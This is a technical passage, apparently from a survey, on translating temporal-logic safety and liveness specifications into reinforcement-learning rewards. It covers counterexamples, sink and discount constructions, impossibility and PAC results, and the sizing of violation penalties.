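The second pair has the same fault. The robot reaches g₁ from the start with probability 1 − p, and when it lands in g₀ by mistake, it returns to the start with probability p. The equation becomes V = (1 − p) + p²V, which gives V = 1/(1 + p). A perfectly safe policy exists, but at p = 0.5 both pairs lead to a policy that satisfies the formula with probability 2/3 and enters the forbidden cell with probability 1/3.

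Increasing the ratio R₋/R₊, the change recommended in the claim, only makes the safe policy compare worse with the policy that risks b. At p = 0.5, the safe policy's average reward under the first pair is (R₊ − R₋)/2, against 2R₊/3 for the riskier policy. The automaton in the 2018 paper assigns no penalty to the state it reaches after b, but adding the same penalty of R₋ per step there would not help either. A robot in the wrong cell would then incur R₋ at every step if it rested. If it moved, it would incur at most R₋ per step and might reach the right cell. The problem arises because the designer has to choose a pair in advance, while the best place to settle depends on where the robot ends up by chance.

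In the second counterexample, the automaton has only one pair and its B is empty, so there is nothing to choose. The formula is (G ¬blue) ∧ (GF green), "never blue, and green infinitely often". From Cell 0, which has neither colour, the robot has two options:

- Action *a* leads to Cell 3, which is green, and from there the robot returns to Cell 0. Repeating this satisfies the formula with probability 1, and the robot is on green at every second step.
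- Action *b* leads with probability p to Cell 2, where the robot can stay on green forever, and with probability 1 − p to Cell 1, which is blue.

With a reward of 1 for each accepting transition, the first option averages 1/2 per step. The second option averages 1 if the robot reaches Cell 2 and 0 if it reaches the blue cell, so its expected average is p. The second option is optimal when p is above 1/2, despite the risk. At p = 0.9, it averages 0.9 per step, compared with 0.5 for the first option, but violates the formula one time in ten.

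Discounting doesn't help here. If the learner receives the reward as it leaves a green cell, the safe option is worth γ/(1 − γ²) and the risky one pγ/(1 − γ), so the risky option is better whenever p is greater than 1/(1 + γ). That threshold is 0.526 at γ = 0.9 and falls towards 1/2 as γ rises. A higher γ therefore favours the risky option, whereas in the battery example it made the safer policy optimal. At p = 0.9, the robot takes the safe option only if γ is below 1/9.

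A Büchi automaton has a single set of accepting transitions, so it avoids the choice between pairs that caused the failure in the first counterexample. Rewarding each of its accepting transitions can still cause the failure in the second, because the average reward measures how often the robot visits green, while the formula requires only that the visits never stop.

### A chance of ending the episode at each accepting transition

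Hahn and colleagues remove the dependence on frequency by adding one state, the sink, to the product MDP. Whenever the agent makes an accepting transition, it moves to the sink with probability 1 − ζ, where 0 < ζ < 1, and otherwise continues. The agent can never leave the sink, and it receives a reward of 1 per step there and no reward anywhere else. A policy's average reward is then its probability of reaching the sink. In software, a designer can get the same effect without changing the environment by giving each accepting transition a probability 1 − ζ of ending the episode with a reward of 1.

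A run with N accepting transitions reaches the sink with probability 1 − ζᴺ, and a run with infinitely many reaches it with probability 1. This probability is (1 − ζ) times the eventual-discounting return with γ = ζ, so the two methods rank policies identically.

In the second counterexample, the safe option now reaches the sink with probability 1 for any ζ, because the visits to green never stop. Choosing *b* and staying in Cell 2 reaches the sink with probability p. The interval between visits no longer matters, and the safe policy is optimal.

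The general proof starts from the fact that a policy is at least as likely to reach the sink as to satisfy the automaton's condition. Any excess comes from runs that make some accepting transitions and then fail. In a finite product, a run under a fixed memoryless policy eventually settles into a set of states that it never leaves and keeps revisiting. If that set contains an accepting transition, the run is certain to reach the sink. Otherwise, it can reach the sink only before it settles. A run that makes k accepting transitions before settling has probability 1 − ζᵏ of reaching the sink on one of them, which is at most k(1 − ζ). The excess is therefore at most (1 − ζ)f, where f is the expected number of accepting transitions before the run settles.

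Some deterministic memoryless policy is always optimal on the product, and there are finitely many of them. Let δ be the gap in satisfaction probability between the best of these policies and the best of the rest, and let f_max be the largest value of f. Now choose ζ so that

(1 − ζ) · f_max < δ.

The overestimate for an inferior policy is then smaller than the gap, so that policy is still less likely to reach the sink than the best policy is. The result for the product also holds in the original environment because of the translation from LTL to automata that Hahn and colleagues use.

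In the battery example, if every step without a fire is an accepting transition, keeping the battery produces 20 of them before the fire, so f_max is 20. The satisfaction probabilities are 0.5 for ejecting and 0 for keeping, so δ is 0.5. The condition therefore requires ζ to be above 0.975. The exact requirement, 1 − ζ²⁰ < 0.5, is slightly weaker and holds for ζ above about 0.966. This is the same threshold as for γ in the table, because ζ acts as an ordinary discount factor with this automaton.

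A designer can't compute the threshold without knowing f_max and δ, both of which depend on the unknown transition probabilities. If some policy satisfies the formula with probability 1, however, every ζ works. A policy that could end up in a failing set of states has some chance of never reaching the sink, so only policies that satisfy the formula with probability 1 can reach the sink with probability 1.

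Hahn and colleagues tested the construction with Q-learning on 21 small models, the largest of which had 122 environment states. They used Mungojerrie, a tool that includes a model checker with full access to the model. The checker confirmed the satisfaction probabilities that the learner computed, including 1 on both counterexamples and 0.823 on a small frozen-lake grid, the highest any policy can achieve there.

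Their experiment with a model called "deferred" shows that the choice of ζ can matter even when the theorem allows any value. The model has 41 states, and its only decision is between two chains. Chain *a* has accepting transitions throughout but ends in a loop without any. Chain *b* has accepting transitions only in its final loop, so it is the only one that satisfies the formula. The researchers kept training fixed at 20,000 episodes of 80 steps, varied ζ and averaged five runs for each value.

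At low ζ, the learner rated the chains as equally good. The tool mixes actions evenly when their estimates tie, so the policy satisfied the formula with probability 0.5. As ζ rose, that probability jumped to 1. If chain *a* contains 20 accepting transitions, it reaches the sink with probability 1 − ζ²⁰. At ζ = 0.5 this is 0.999999, which no learner working from samples could tell apart from 1. It falls to 0.18 at ζ = 0.99 and 0.002 at ζ = 0.9999.

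A high ζ also makes rewards rare. At ζ = 0.9999, an agent needs 10,000 accepting transitions on average to earn one reward. An 80-step episode that takes chain *b* leaves time for about 60, so only about 0.6% of such episodes would earn a reward. If a designer doesn't know the threshold and sets ζ very high as a precaution, the agent will need much more training.

Choosing actions with the highest learned value can still produce a policy that violates the formula when actions tie. Hahn and colleagues describe a product with a single state and two actions that both lead back to it, the first through an accepting transition and the second through a non-accepting one. Both actions have a value of 1, because choosing the second once does no harm if the agent chooses the first later. A policy that always takes the second action never satisfies the formula and earns no reward, but a program that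 breaks ties badly could still output it. Choosing between the tied actions with equal probability, as the tool does, produces infinitely many accepting transitions with probability 1.

### Two discount factors

A second discount factor can break such ties by slightly reducing the return when the agent delays. *Sample Efficient Model-free Reinforcement Learning from LTL Specifications with Optimality Guarantees* (Shao and Kwiatkowska, 2023) describes a general form of this idea. Entering an accepting state earns a small reward r, and the discount factor for that step is 1 − r. All other steps earn nothing and have a discount factor γ. If γ is 1 and r is always 1 − ζ, the return is exactly the probability of reaching the sink in the earlier construction. If γ is below 1, the agent gets a higher return by making the next accepting transition sooner, and the contraction that helps Q-learning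 converge also applies to the non-accepting steps.

However, slow but successful policies lose value. Suppose r = 0.1, and compare again the policy that is certain to make progress every tenth step with the one that makes progress at every step with probability 0.5 and otherwise fails. The second has value 0.5 for any γ. The first has value 0.92 at γ = 0.999, 0.51 at γ = 0.99 and 0.33 at γ = 0.98, so at γ = 0.98 the policy that fails half the time is optimal. The discount for ordinary steps has to be much closer to 1 than the discount for accepting steps, and how much closer depends on how long good policies take between accepting transitions.

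Shao and Kwiatkowska note that Bozkurt and colleagues published a discounted method with an optimality guarantee in 2019, but that its discount factor depends on assumptions about the unknown environment. They also credit *Faithful and Effective Reward Schemes for Model-Free Reinforcement Learning of Omega-Regular Objectives* (Hahn, Perez and colleagues, 2020) with adding two discount factors to the sink construction under a similar guarantee. They object that earlier work usually proves only that suitable parameters exist, or gives bounds so strict that learning becomes inefficient.

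Their own theorem also says that suitable values exist: an upper limit U on the rewards and a discount factor γ for which every optimal deterministic memoryless policy on the product maximises the satisfaction probability. But their proof sketch goes further and gives formulas for both. Let C₁ be the expected number of visits to accepting states before a run settles into failure, C₂ the expected number of visits to non-accepting states before a run settles into success, and N the expected number of steps between accepting states after that. They recommend

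U = 1/C₁ and γ = 1 − 1/(C₁N + C₂).

In one of their examples, C₁ and C₂ are at most 10 and N is 1, which gives U = 0.1 and γ = 0.95. They also propose bounds for a designer who knows only the number of environment states and the smallest non-zero transition probability. C₁ and C₂ are bounded by the number of states divided by that probability, and N by the number of states. For 100 states and a smallest probability of 0.1, these bounds give U = 0.001 and γ = 1 − 1/101,000, or about 0.99999, which would make learning very slow.

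Even so, the formulas for U and γ can't be sufficient, because they leave out δ, the gap between the best policy and the next best. In the battery example, C₁ is 20, so U is 0.05. If every safe step gives this reward, keeping the battery is worth 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 0.64, while ejecting it is worth at most 0.5. The policy that is certain to cause a fire is then optimal again. A smaller U would correct this, so the theorem that suitable values exist still holds. But a designer should treat the formulas as a starting point and check the trained policy's satisfaction probability directly, as Shao and Kwiatkowska do with a model checker.

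Their method also lets the reward depend on how many accepting states the run has visited, which a counter records up to a maximum K. In their example, a robot can easily find a row of accepting squares that ends in failure, while the route to lasting success requires more exploration and passes through a gate that may send the robot the wrong way. With K = 10, the designer can make the first few rewards tiny and later ones larger, so that the row earns little. The learner doesn't need separate estimates for each value of the counter, because the optimal policy doesn't depend on the count. In their experiments, the method combined with counterfactual experience learned from fewer samples than earlier methods.

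### Average reward and a single unbroken run

Average reward seems to avoid the choice of a discount factor, and for pure safety it gives another simple faithful reward. The agent receives 1 for each step until the automaton enters a violated state, and 0 from then on. Because the automaton never leaves that state, a run that ever breaks the rule averages 0, while a run that never breaks it averages 1. A policy's average reward is therefore its probability of satisfying the specification. A one-off penalty would not work here because it would disappear in the average.

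This works only if the run never restarts. Suppose ejecting the battery started a fire 99% of the time, and the software reset everything after each fire. The robot would cause 99 fires on average before an ejection succeeded, and would then earn 1 per step forever. Its average reward would be 1, the same as if it had never caused a fire. But without resets, a learner that commits one violation receives only zeros afterward and can't return to the states where its choices mattered.

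For more general formulas, rewarding each accepting transition is not enough, as the blue and green cells showed. In their 2024 paper on optimality-preserving translation, Le and colleagues prove that a reward machine with finite memory can convert any LTL formula into an average-reward objective whose optimal policies are all optimal for the formula. They find those policies by approximately solving a sequence of discounted problems. The learner is guaranteed to reach an optimal policy only in the limit, so a designer can't use the guarantee to judge how good the policy is after a given amount of training.

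Kazemi and colleagues handle a narrower range of formulas and require the agent to learn in one continuous run, without resets. Average-reward algorithms generally need a communicating environment, in which the agent can get from any state to any other under some policy. Combining such an environment with an automaton can destroy this property, because the automaton may have states it can never leave. Kazemi and colleagues therefore construct reward machines that preserve the property.

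The construction covers absolute liveness formulas, which no finite stretch of behaviour can violate. A satisfiable formula φ belongs to this class if it is equivalent to F φ, meaning that satisfying it from some later point on is enough. *GF charger* qualifies because a robot that stays away from its charger for a year can still return to it infinitely often afterwards. In a communicating environment, the maximum probability of satisfying such a formula is either 0 or 1. The method can also maximise the average of a separate task reward among the policies most likely to satisfy the formula.

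*Translating Omega-Regular Specifications to Average Objectives for Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, by Kazemi, Perez and colleagues, was the first version of this work and required a communicating environment. The later paper extends the results to weakly communicating environments, where some states may not be mutually reachable. In its experiments, the method reliably found optimal policies without resets, including in cases where earlier methods failed because their products were not communicating. With resets, it took about as long to train as the competing methods.

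These conditions rule out ordinary safety formulas. *G ¬fall* has bad prefixes, so it is not an absolute liveness formula. A designer could replace it with *FG ¬fall*, which does qualify, but it only requires the falls to stop eventually, so a robot could fall a thousand times and still satisfy it. The requirement on the environment also excludes many of the cases where safety matters most. If one bad fall can break the robot permanently, but the robot could also keep working forever, the environment is not even weakly communicating, because the robot can't get back from the broken state to the working ones.

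## What no reward can guarantee without knowledge of the environment

Discounted rewards are faithful only when their parameters are set to values that depend on the unknown transition probabilities, and undiscounted rewards offer no guarantee after a finite amount of training. Two papers from 2021 show that no reward avoids both problems.

### A loop that leaks

Suppose a robot must obey *G ¬stairwell* and can park in either of two docks. The left dock is level, but the right one slopes slightly, and at every step there the robot has a 0.1% chance of rolling into the stairwell.

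| Steps parked | Probability of staying safe, level dock | Probability of staying safe, sloping dock |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 0.90 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 0.37 |
| 10,000 | 1 | 0.00005 |
| Forever | 1 | 0 |

After 100 steps in each dock, a learner has most likely seen no accidents and has no reason to prefer either dock. It needs 2,995 steps in the sloping dock for a 95% chance of seeing at least one accident. If accidents were a thousand times rarer, it would need about 3 million. However long the learner watches, the risk of an accident per step could be so small that it would probably see none, yet that risk would still reduce the probability of satisfying the formula from 1 to 0.

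The expected discounted penalty is nearly the same for the sloping dock as for a level one. With a penalty of 1 and γ = 0.9, it is 0.001/(1 − 0.9 × 0.999), or about 0.01, for the sloping dock. A learner that mistakes the sloping dock for a level one therefore loses only about 0.01 of return, but its probability of satisfying the specification falls to zero.

### Reducing one learning task to another

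Alur and colleagues treat turning a formula into a reward as a reduction between learning tasks, each consisting of an environment and a specification. The simplest reduction, the optimality-preserving translation, replaces only the specification. They prove that for some environments, no translation of a reachability formula such as *F goal* into a discounted reward preserves optimality under all transition probabilities, even if the reward can depend on the whole history. The same holds for safety formulas.

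For the proof, suppose one action leads straight to the goal and another leads to a waiting room that the robot never leaves. A faithful reward must give the first action a higher return, by some margin. Now suppose the probabilities change slightly, so that the first action has a small chance of never reaching the goal, and a robot in the waiting room has a small chance at each step of moving to the goal. Waiting now reaches the goal with probability 1, so it should be optimal. But a discounted return depends almost entirely on the early steps, when the robot is very likely still in the waiting room. If the changes are small enough, the first action still has the higher return.

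A sampling-based reduction can also change the environment. The only restriction is that software must be able to simulate the new environment without knowing the original's transition probabilities. Each new state contains an original state plus extra information. At each step, the simulator takes at most one action in the original environment, then updates the extra information. The product MDP fits this description, with the automaton state as the extra information, and so does the ζ construction, which only adds a coin toss. The reduction also includes a rule that turns each policy for the new task into a policy for the original one.

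These reductions preserve optimality in the same sense as translations do. A reduction is robust if near-optimal policies also carry over, meaning that for every ε > 0 there is an ε′ > 0 such that any policy within ε′ of the best value in the new task becomes a policy within ε of the best value in the original. A robust reduction also preserves exact optima. Robustness matters more in practice because learners with finite data usually return near-optimal policies.

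In the example of the two docks, ε′ may have to be much smaller than ε. A policy that chooses the sloping dock with probability x loses x in satisfaction probability but only about 0.01x in discounted return, so ε′ must be about a hundredth of ε. With the gentler slope, ε′ must be about a hundred-thousandth of ε. The definition allows this because ε′ can depend on the environment.

### The impossibility theorem

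Alur and colleagues prove that, even with this allowance, no robust sampling-based reduction turns safety or reachability specifications into discounted rewards. The proof relies on the fact that, under discounted rewards, an optimal policy for a sufficiently accurate model is near-optimal in the real environment, while under safety specifications it may not be.

In a version of their counterexample, a robot stands on a ledge. If it stays, it falls with probability δ at each step. If it jumps, it lands on permanently safe ground with probability δ and otherwise crashes. When δ is 0, staying is safe and jumping always ends in a crash. When δ is even slightly above 0, a robot that stays forever is certain to fall eventually, so the best policy is to jump immediately and survive with probability δ. An engineer who estimates δ as 0.001 when it is 0 would compute a policy that is certain to crash.

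Suppose a robust reduction to discounted rewards existed and were applied to the ledge with δ = 0 and to the ledge with a tiny positive δ. The states, actions and labels are the same, so the reduction must produce the same simulator and reward for both. Because the simulator takes at most one real step per simulated step, the two simulated environments also differ by at most δ in every transition probability. An optimal policy for the second simulated environment is then near-optimal for the first, since small changes in transition probabilities have little effect on discounted reward. The reduction must therefore turn this one policy into a policy that is near-optimal on the first ledge and optimal on the second. But the first requires staying and the second requires jumping, so the reduction cannot exist.

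The argument also works if the simulator can take any fixed number of real steps at a time. Whether an unbounded number would help is an open problem, and Alur and colleagues note that such a simulator could be very slow. The theorem covers any target objective that tolerates small model errors and has an optimal policy. It does not cover average reward, which is as sensitive to those errors as the formula itself. With a reward of 1 per safe step, the average is 1 on the level dock and 0 on the sloping dock, however gentle the slope.

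### Limits on learning from finite samples

The sensitivity also limits learners that use no reward at all. A probably approximately correct (PAC) algorithm returns a policy within ε of the best, with probability at least 1 − δ, after a number of samples fixed in advance. That number can depend on ε, δ, the formula and the numbers of states and actions, but not on the transition probabilities. (Here δ is the allowed chance of failure.)

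*On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives* (Yang, Littman and Carbin, 2021) proves that an LTL formula is PAC-learnable if and only if it is finitary, meaning that for some fixed horizon H, the first H labels always determine whether a run satisfies the formula. "No fall in the first 1,000 steps" is finitary, but *G ¬fall* is not. The alarm rule isn't finitary either, because there may always be another alarm, even though each one has a two-step deadline.

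Their proof uses a pair of environments that look identical until a rare event occurs. With the docks, this means that either the left one or the right one slopes, and the learner doesn't know which. Until it sees an accident, it can only guess, so in at least one of the two environments it is wrong at least half the time. If the chance of rolling is p per step, N samples contain no accident with probability at least (1 − p)ᴺ. The chance of failure is therefore at least half of that, which gives

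N ≥ log(2δ)/log(1 − p).

For 90% confidence, the learner needs at least 1,609 samples when p is 0.001 and about 1.6 million when p is one in a million. No fixed number of samples is enough for every p. A simulator that can start in any state doesn't help, because the bound holds even when the learner can sample any action in any state.

Yang and colleagues extend the result to all other non-finitary formulas. They show that each formula has a sequence of labels that can repeat any number of times without settling the outcome. When they attach those labels to the states where the agent waits for the rare event, the same bound applies.

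Alur and colleagues independently prove the result for safety specifications, using a definition in which the learner outputs a policy after every step and may output at most N bad ones in total. Suppose the leak is so small that the learner probably learns nothing in the first 2N + 1 steps. More than half of the policies from those steps would have to be good if the left dock slopes, and more than half if the right one does. At least one policy would then be good in both cases, which is impossible for ε below 1/2.

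Yang and colleagues also tested published algorithms, including those of Sadigh et al. and Hahn et al. In one environment, they varied the probability of the crucial transition from 0.1 down to 0.001 and the number of samples from 10 to 100,000. For the Q-learning method whose results they plot, the chance of finding a near-optimal policy rose from 0 to 1 in every case, but rarer transitions required more samples. A designer who doesn't know the transition probability therefore can't tell how likely a training run is to have found a near-optimal policy.

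### Why faithful rewards still exist

These results are consistent with the proofs that every finite environment has some ζ or γ that works. Those proofs choose the parameter after fixing the environment, while the impossibility results concern a single procedure that must work in all environments. If the alternative to the sloping dock is a one-in-two gamble like ejecting the battery, a discounted penalty ranks the two correctly only if γ is above about 1 − p, which is 0.999 for the original slope and 0.999999 for the gentler one. For any fixed γ, a learner can find a near-optimal policy for the discounted task from finite data, but it can't determine from that data whether γ was high enough.

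*Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives* (Le, Wagner and colleagues, 2024) gives an exact reduction that needs no such parameter. The reduction is also robust, in the sense that a policy within ε of the best average reward is within ε of the best satisfaction probability. This is compatible with the impossibility theorem because the reduction targets average reward, which is sensitive to model errors.

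Their reward machine records every observed transition and uses this record to compute where the agent could stay forever and satisfy the formula. It gives a reward of 1 per step while the agent stays there and takes the prescribed actions, and it updates the computation when a new transition appears. In the sloping dock, the machine would give 1 per step until the robot rolled into the stairwell, and 0 from then on. The average reward over an infinite run is correct, but the average over the first 100 steps would usually be misleading.

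The same problem explains why their learning algorithm is guaranteed to succeed only in the limit. In round k, it solves a discounted problem with γ = 1 − 1/k to within 1/k of the best value, with a failure probability of at most 1/k². These probabilities add up to at most about 1.64, so fewer than two rounds fail on average. From some round onwards, every policy it returns is optimal, but that round depends on the unknown transition probabilities.

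*Eventual Discounting Temporal Logic Counterfactual Experience Replay* (2023) acknowledges that eventual discounting can't provide a PAC guarantee for general LTL either. It argues that even when the method fails, the chosen policy is difficult to distinguish from a successful one. This is reassuring for optimisation but a problem for safety, because an unsafe policy may be mistaken for a safe one.

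### Changing the requirement

One way to recover a guarantee is to require safety for only a fixed number of steps. Over 1,000 steps, a leak of 0.00001 per step causes an accident at most 1% of the time, so a learner that can tolerate this risk only has to rule out larger leaks. It can do so with 95% confidence after about 300,000 uneventful steps in a dock. The guarantee doesn't cover anything after step 1,000. Such formulas are also long when written directly in LTL, since "safe for 100 steps" needs 100 separate terms, and Yang and colleagues point to specification languages that express them more compactly.

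Another option is to discount the logic itself, for example by letting "always" expire with probability 0.01 after each step. The sloping dock would then satisfy "always safe" with probability 0.91, although the robot is certain to fall eventually. The formula becomes easier to learn because it barely penalises distant accidents. *Policy Synthesis and Reinforcement Learning for Discounted LTL* (2023) describes several such logics and notes that one, geometric LTL, has no clear meaning when operators are nested. For another of these logics, nobody knew whether any algorithm could always compute a suitable policy, even with a known MDP.

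### Knowing more about the environment

A designer can keep the original formula if they know a lower bound, usually written p_min, on the probability of every possible transition. Suppose p_min is 0.01. If a dock leaked, 299 steps would reveal it with probability above 95%, so 299 steps without a leak are good evidence that it doesn't leak at all. This conclusion covers the whole infinite run because the assumption rules out smaller leaks. *Certifying Almost-Sure Reachability in Unknown MDPs* (2026) uses p_min in this way for a fixed policy that is certain to reach a target from every state. With a known p_min, finitely many samples are enough to observe progress towards the target with high probability.

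The assumption is demanding because it concerns the rarest accidents, which designers usually know least about. If the designer sets p_min to 0.01 but the dock actually leaks with probability 0.001 per step, there is a 74% chance that 299 steps pass without a leak and the learner wrongly classifies the dock as safe forever. A bound is easier to justify in a simulator whose random events the designer programmed than in a real building.

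*A PAC Learning Algorithm for LTL and Omega-Regular Objectives in MDPs* (Perez, Somenzi and Trivedi, 2023) replaces p_min with the recurrence time T. Whichever memoryless policy the agent follows, a run of T steps has probability at least 1 − ε of entering a set of states that it will never leave and visiting each of them at least twice. The algorithm treats any action with too few samples as certain to succeed, which encourages the agent to try it. The algorithm stops when it has enough data on everything its current policy can reach within T steps.

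The number of samples is polynomial in T and the other parameters. A designer who knows only p_min can use the paper's upper bound on T, but this bound grows exponentially with the number of states. For a sloping dock and a stairwell, with ε = 0.05, the bound is about 15 million steps, while the true value of T is about 3,000. For ten states and a p_min of 0.1, the bound exceeds 700 billion steps.

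Majumdar, Salamati and Soudjani (2024), in *Regret-Free Reinforcement Learning for Temporal Logic Specifications*, give a guarantee that covers all of training. Regret is the sum, over all episodes, of the gap between the best satisfaction probability and that of the policy in use. Their algorithm's regret over K episodes grows in proportion to √K, ignoring logarithmic factors, so the average gap shrinks towards 0. They assume a finite MDP, a known p_min and the ability to reset. Resets let the algorithm handle environments with irreversible failures, which the average-reward method of Kazemi and colleagues excludes.

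The algorithm first uses p_min to learn which transitions exist. It then identifies the sets of product states where the agent can stay forever and satisfy the formula, and learns to reach them while avoiding sets where it would be trapped and unable to satisfy it. In a grid experiment, it converged in fewer episodes than the algorithm of Perez and colleagues. The theoretical bound on the average gap is much weaker than this performance. With ten states, four actions, δ = 0.1 and episodes of at most 100 steps, the bound's largest term alone keeps it above 0.1 until about 70 billion episodes.

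The test for successful sets, as printed, is also too strict for some formulas. It rejects a set containing any state that the run may visit only finitely often. For *FG goal* in a room where the robot can walk anywhere, the whole room forms one set that includes squares outside the goal region, so the test would reject it even though the robot could stay at the goal. Searching for smaller sets inside each large one would fix this. Safety formulas don't have this problem because the automaton never returns from a violated state.

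A designer might know the transition graph instead of p_min. The graph shows which transitions are possible but not their probabilities. This is enough for the two docks, because the graph has an arrow from the sloping dock to the stairwell. The reward machine of Le and colleagues is exponential in size in general, but it is the same size as the automaton when the graph is known.

But knowing the graph isn't always enough for a finite-sample guarantee. Suppose a robot can call a lift with either of two buttons, and whichever it uses, the door opens with a tiny probability at each step. With the first button, the door opens onto the lift nine times out of ten and onto an empty shaft otherwise. The second button reverses these odds. Both buttons have the same arrows in the graph, so the learner still has to wait for the door to open to get any evidence of which is safer. The 2014 PAC algorithm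 by Fu and Topcu, which Perez and colleagues describe as requiring the graph, also needs a time horizon. According to Yang and colleagues, this is the time the environment takes to reach a steady state, which is generally unknown.

Two other recent papers show how much depends on finding the sets where an agent can stay forever. *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning for Constrained Recurrence Objectives* (2025) assumes a simulator that can sample any action in any state, and its sample bounds depend on structural properties of the environment. It calls identifying these sets a fundamental difficulty that ordinary average-reward problems don't have, and leaves the extension to general automaton-based objectives for future work. *Reinforcement Learning for Reachability* (2026) bounds the risk of missing a transition. If a transition has probability at least p, the chance that it stays unseen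 in y attempts is at most (1 − p)ʸ. The paper's optimality guarantee is asymptotic.

None of these guarantees keeps the robot safe while it learns. The algorithms from Perez and colleagues and from Majumdar and colleagues both explore by assuming that rarely tried actions will turn out well, so they would send the robot into an unfamiliar dock to gather data. The robot could get direct evidence that the dock slopes only by ending up in the stairwell.

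## Choosing the penalty when there is also a task reward

Most robots have a task as well as a safety rule, so the designer adds a violation penalty to the task reward. The size of the penalty can then change which policy is optimal. A small penalty can leave an unsafe policy optimal, and in some environments a large one makes it optimal to do nothing. When the penalty is the only reward, doubling its size doubles every policy's expected total penalty, so the safest policy remains optimal.

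### How large a penalty the two-route robot needs

The two-route robot's base reward makes the short route optimal despite its 10% chance of a fall, with a return of 0.81 against 0.6561, so a penalty is useful only if it reverses that order. The fall happens on the first move, which carries no discount. With a penalty of p, the short route is therefore worth 0.81 − 0.1p, and the long route is better when

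p > (0.81 − 0.6561)/0.1 = 1.539.

A penalty of 1, as large as the reward for reaching the goal, would change nothing. A larger penalty would also fail if a later reward cancelled it.

A less dangerous route needs a larger penalty, because rarer falls reduce the expected penalty while the short route still saves three moves. If the chance of a fall is 1%, the short route is worth 0.891 − 0.01p, and the threshold rises to 23.49.

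| Chance of a fall on the short route | Its return without a penalty | Penalty needed |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.81 | 1.539 |
| 1% | 0.891 | 23.49 |
| 0.1% | 0.8991 | 243.0 |
| 0.01% | 0.89991 | 2,438.1 |

A designer who doesn't know the chance of a fall can't compute the threshold. A penalty of 100 makes the long route optimal only if the chance is above about 1 in 414. Below that, the robot takes the short route and occasionally falls. This is the right choice if a fall is 100 times as bad as reaching the goal is good, but a designer who wrote *G ¬fall* probably didn't have such a ratio in mind.

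In a finite environment where some policy has no risk, a large enough penalty p always makes a safe policy optimal. The product MDP has finitely many deterministic memoryless policies. Each unsafe one has a positive expected penalty that grows in proportion to p, so a safe policy is better once p is large enough. The threshold depends on the smallest risk among the unsafe policies, which is usually the hardest to measure.

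### A bound for deterministic environments

When every action has only one possible outcome, each policy either violates the rule or doesn't, so small risks are not a problem. For this case, *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* (Thomas, Luo and Ma, 2022) derives a sufficient penalty from the range of rewards and how long failure takes.

A state is irrecoverable if it is not yet unsafe but every sequence of actions leads to an unsafe state. For example, a car may be moving too fast to stop before it hits a pedestrian. With a temporal-logic rule, the unsafe states are the violated states of the product MDP. Suppose a robot must stop within a set number of steps after an alarm and can slow down by only one notch per step. If it is still at full speed with one step left, its state is irrecoverable.

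Suppose a violation follows at most H steps after any action that makes it inevitable. Ordinary rewards lie between r_min and r_max, and after a violation the agent receives −C on every step forever. At best, an agent that takes the fatal action collects r_max for H steps and then −C, which is worth

(r_max(1 − γᴴ) − Cγᴴ)/(1 − γ).

An agent that stays safe collects at least r_min on every step, worth r_min/(1 − γ). Staying safe is therefore always better if

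C > (r_max − r_min)/γᴴ − r_max.

With rewards from 0 to 1 and γ = 0.99, the bound is about 0.11 for H = 10, 1.73 for H = 100 and 151 for H = 500. It rises steeply because discounting shrinks a delayed penalty, to less than 1% of its size after 500 steps. These bounds are for a penalty applied at every step. A one-off penalty would have to be 100 times as large to have the same effect.

Deadlines in a formula can lengthen the delay. In the Seaquest example, a submarine that picks up a diver when it is too deep to surface within 30 steps is already certain to violate the formula, but the automaton does not register the violation until the deadline passes. With H = 30, the bound is about 0.35 per step.

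H has to include the fatal action. Thomas and colleagues count the horizon from the irrecoverable state, one step later, so their printed bound is slightly too low. For a ten-step horizon, their bound is 0.106, but the correct value is 0.117.

Their algorithm learns a model of the environment and trains the policy partly on ten-step runs simulated with that model. After each episode it recalculates C from the smallest and largest rewards seen so far, using H = 10. If failure could take 100 steps, this penalty might be far too small. A policy that earned 1 per step for 100 steps and then failed would be worth about 59, while a safe policy that earned nothing would be worth 0.

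The paper also proves a safety result for imperfect models. The proof requires a model that predicts a set of possible next states, always including the true one, and a learner that plans for the worst of them. It doesn't cover the tested software, which plans for the average prediction because planning for the worst made the agent explore too little.

An appendix outlines an extension to random outcomes. It groups actions by whether their lowest achievable risk of failure is below p or at least p, and assumes that the riskier actions lead to failure within H steps with probability at least q. The formula for C then divides by qγᴴ − p. But according to the appendix, q can't exceed p, which would make the divisor negative and reverse the inequality, so the formula would give no minimum penalty.

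q can exceed p when no action has a risk between the two. The two-route robot's choices have risks of 0 and 0.1, so p = 0.05 and q = 0.1 would work. But if one action has a risk just below p and another just above it, their expected penalties are almost equal, and a small difference in task reward can determine which action is optimal.

### Safe value functions

A designer wants the penalty to produce a policy that avoids violations and does the task as well as any safe policy can. *Safe Value Functions* (Massiani, Heim and colleagues, 2021) gives conditions under which a penalty achieves both.

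Their central concept is the viability kernel, the set of states from which some policy can avoid failure forever. They assume deterministic outcomes, bounded rewards, a discount factor below 1, a fixed limit T on how long a run can last after leaving the kernel, and the existence of an optimal policy. They prove that, under these conditions, there is a finite threshold p* such that with any one-off penalty above p*, every optimal policy is safe from every state in the kernel and has the highest return of all safe policies. A safe value function is one whose optimal policies all have both properties.

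A penalty far above the threshold does no harm in this theorem, because safe policies never incur it and their returns stay the same. A run normally ends when it fails, but the result also holds if the run continues, with a higher threshold to offset the reward the agent can still collect.

The formula for p* has the same exponential dependence on delay as the per-step bound from Thomas and colleagues. With rewards from 0 to 1, γ = 0.99 and failure at most ten steps after the fatal action, the formula gives a one-off penalty of about 11.6, while the per-step bound adds up to about 10.6.

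The task reward can greatly change the threshold. Massiani and colleagues simulate a satellite that fails if it crashes or drifts out of radio range, with a discount factor of 0.6. With a reward of 1 only for resting at the target altitude, any penalty above zero is enough. With the same reward for being near that altitude at any speed, the threshold is 111. This is because a satellite moving too fast to be saved still earns reward as it passes the target altitude, and a failure ten steps later is discounted to 0.6% of the penalty. With a reward that instead penalises high speed and fuel use, the threshold is 136, because some safe manoeuvres would lose more reward than failing would if the penalty were smaller.

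They recommend placing positive rewards where the agent can remain safe and negative ones where it can't, because this placement never raises the threshold. They also recommend penalising a doomed run as early as possible. For the alarm rule, that would mean penalising the robot when it is moving too fast to stop in time, rather than when the deadline passes. The formula alone doesn't identify such states, so the designer needs to know something about the robot's brakes.

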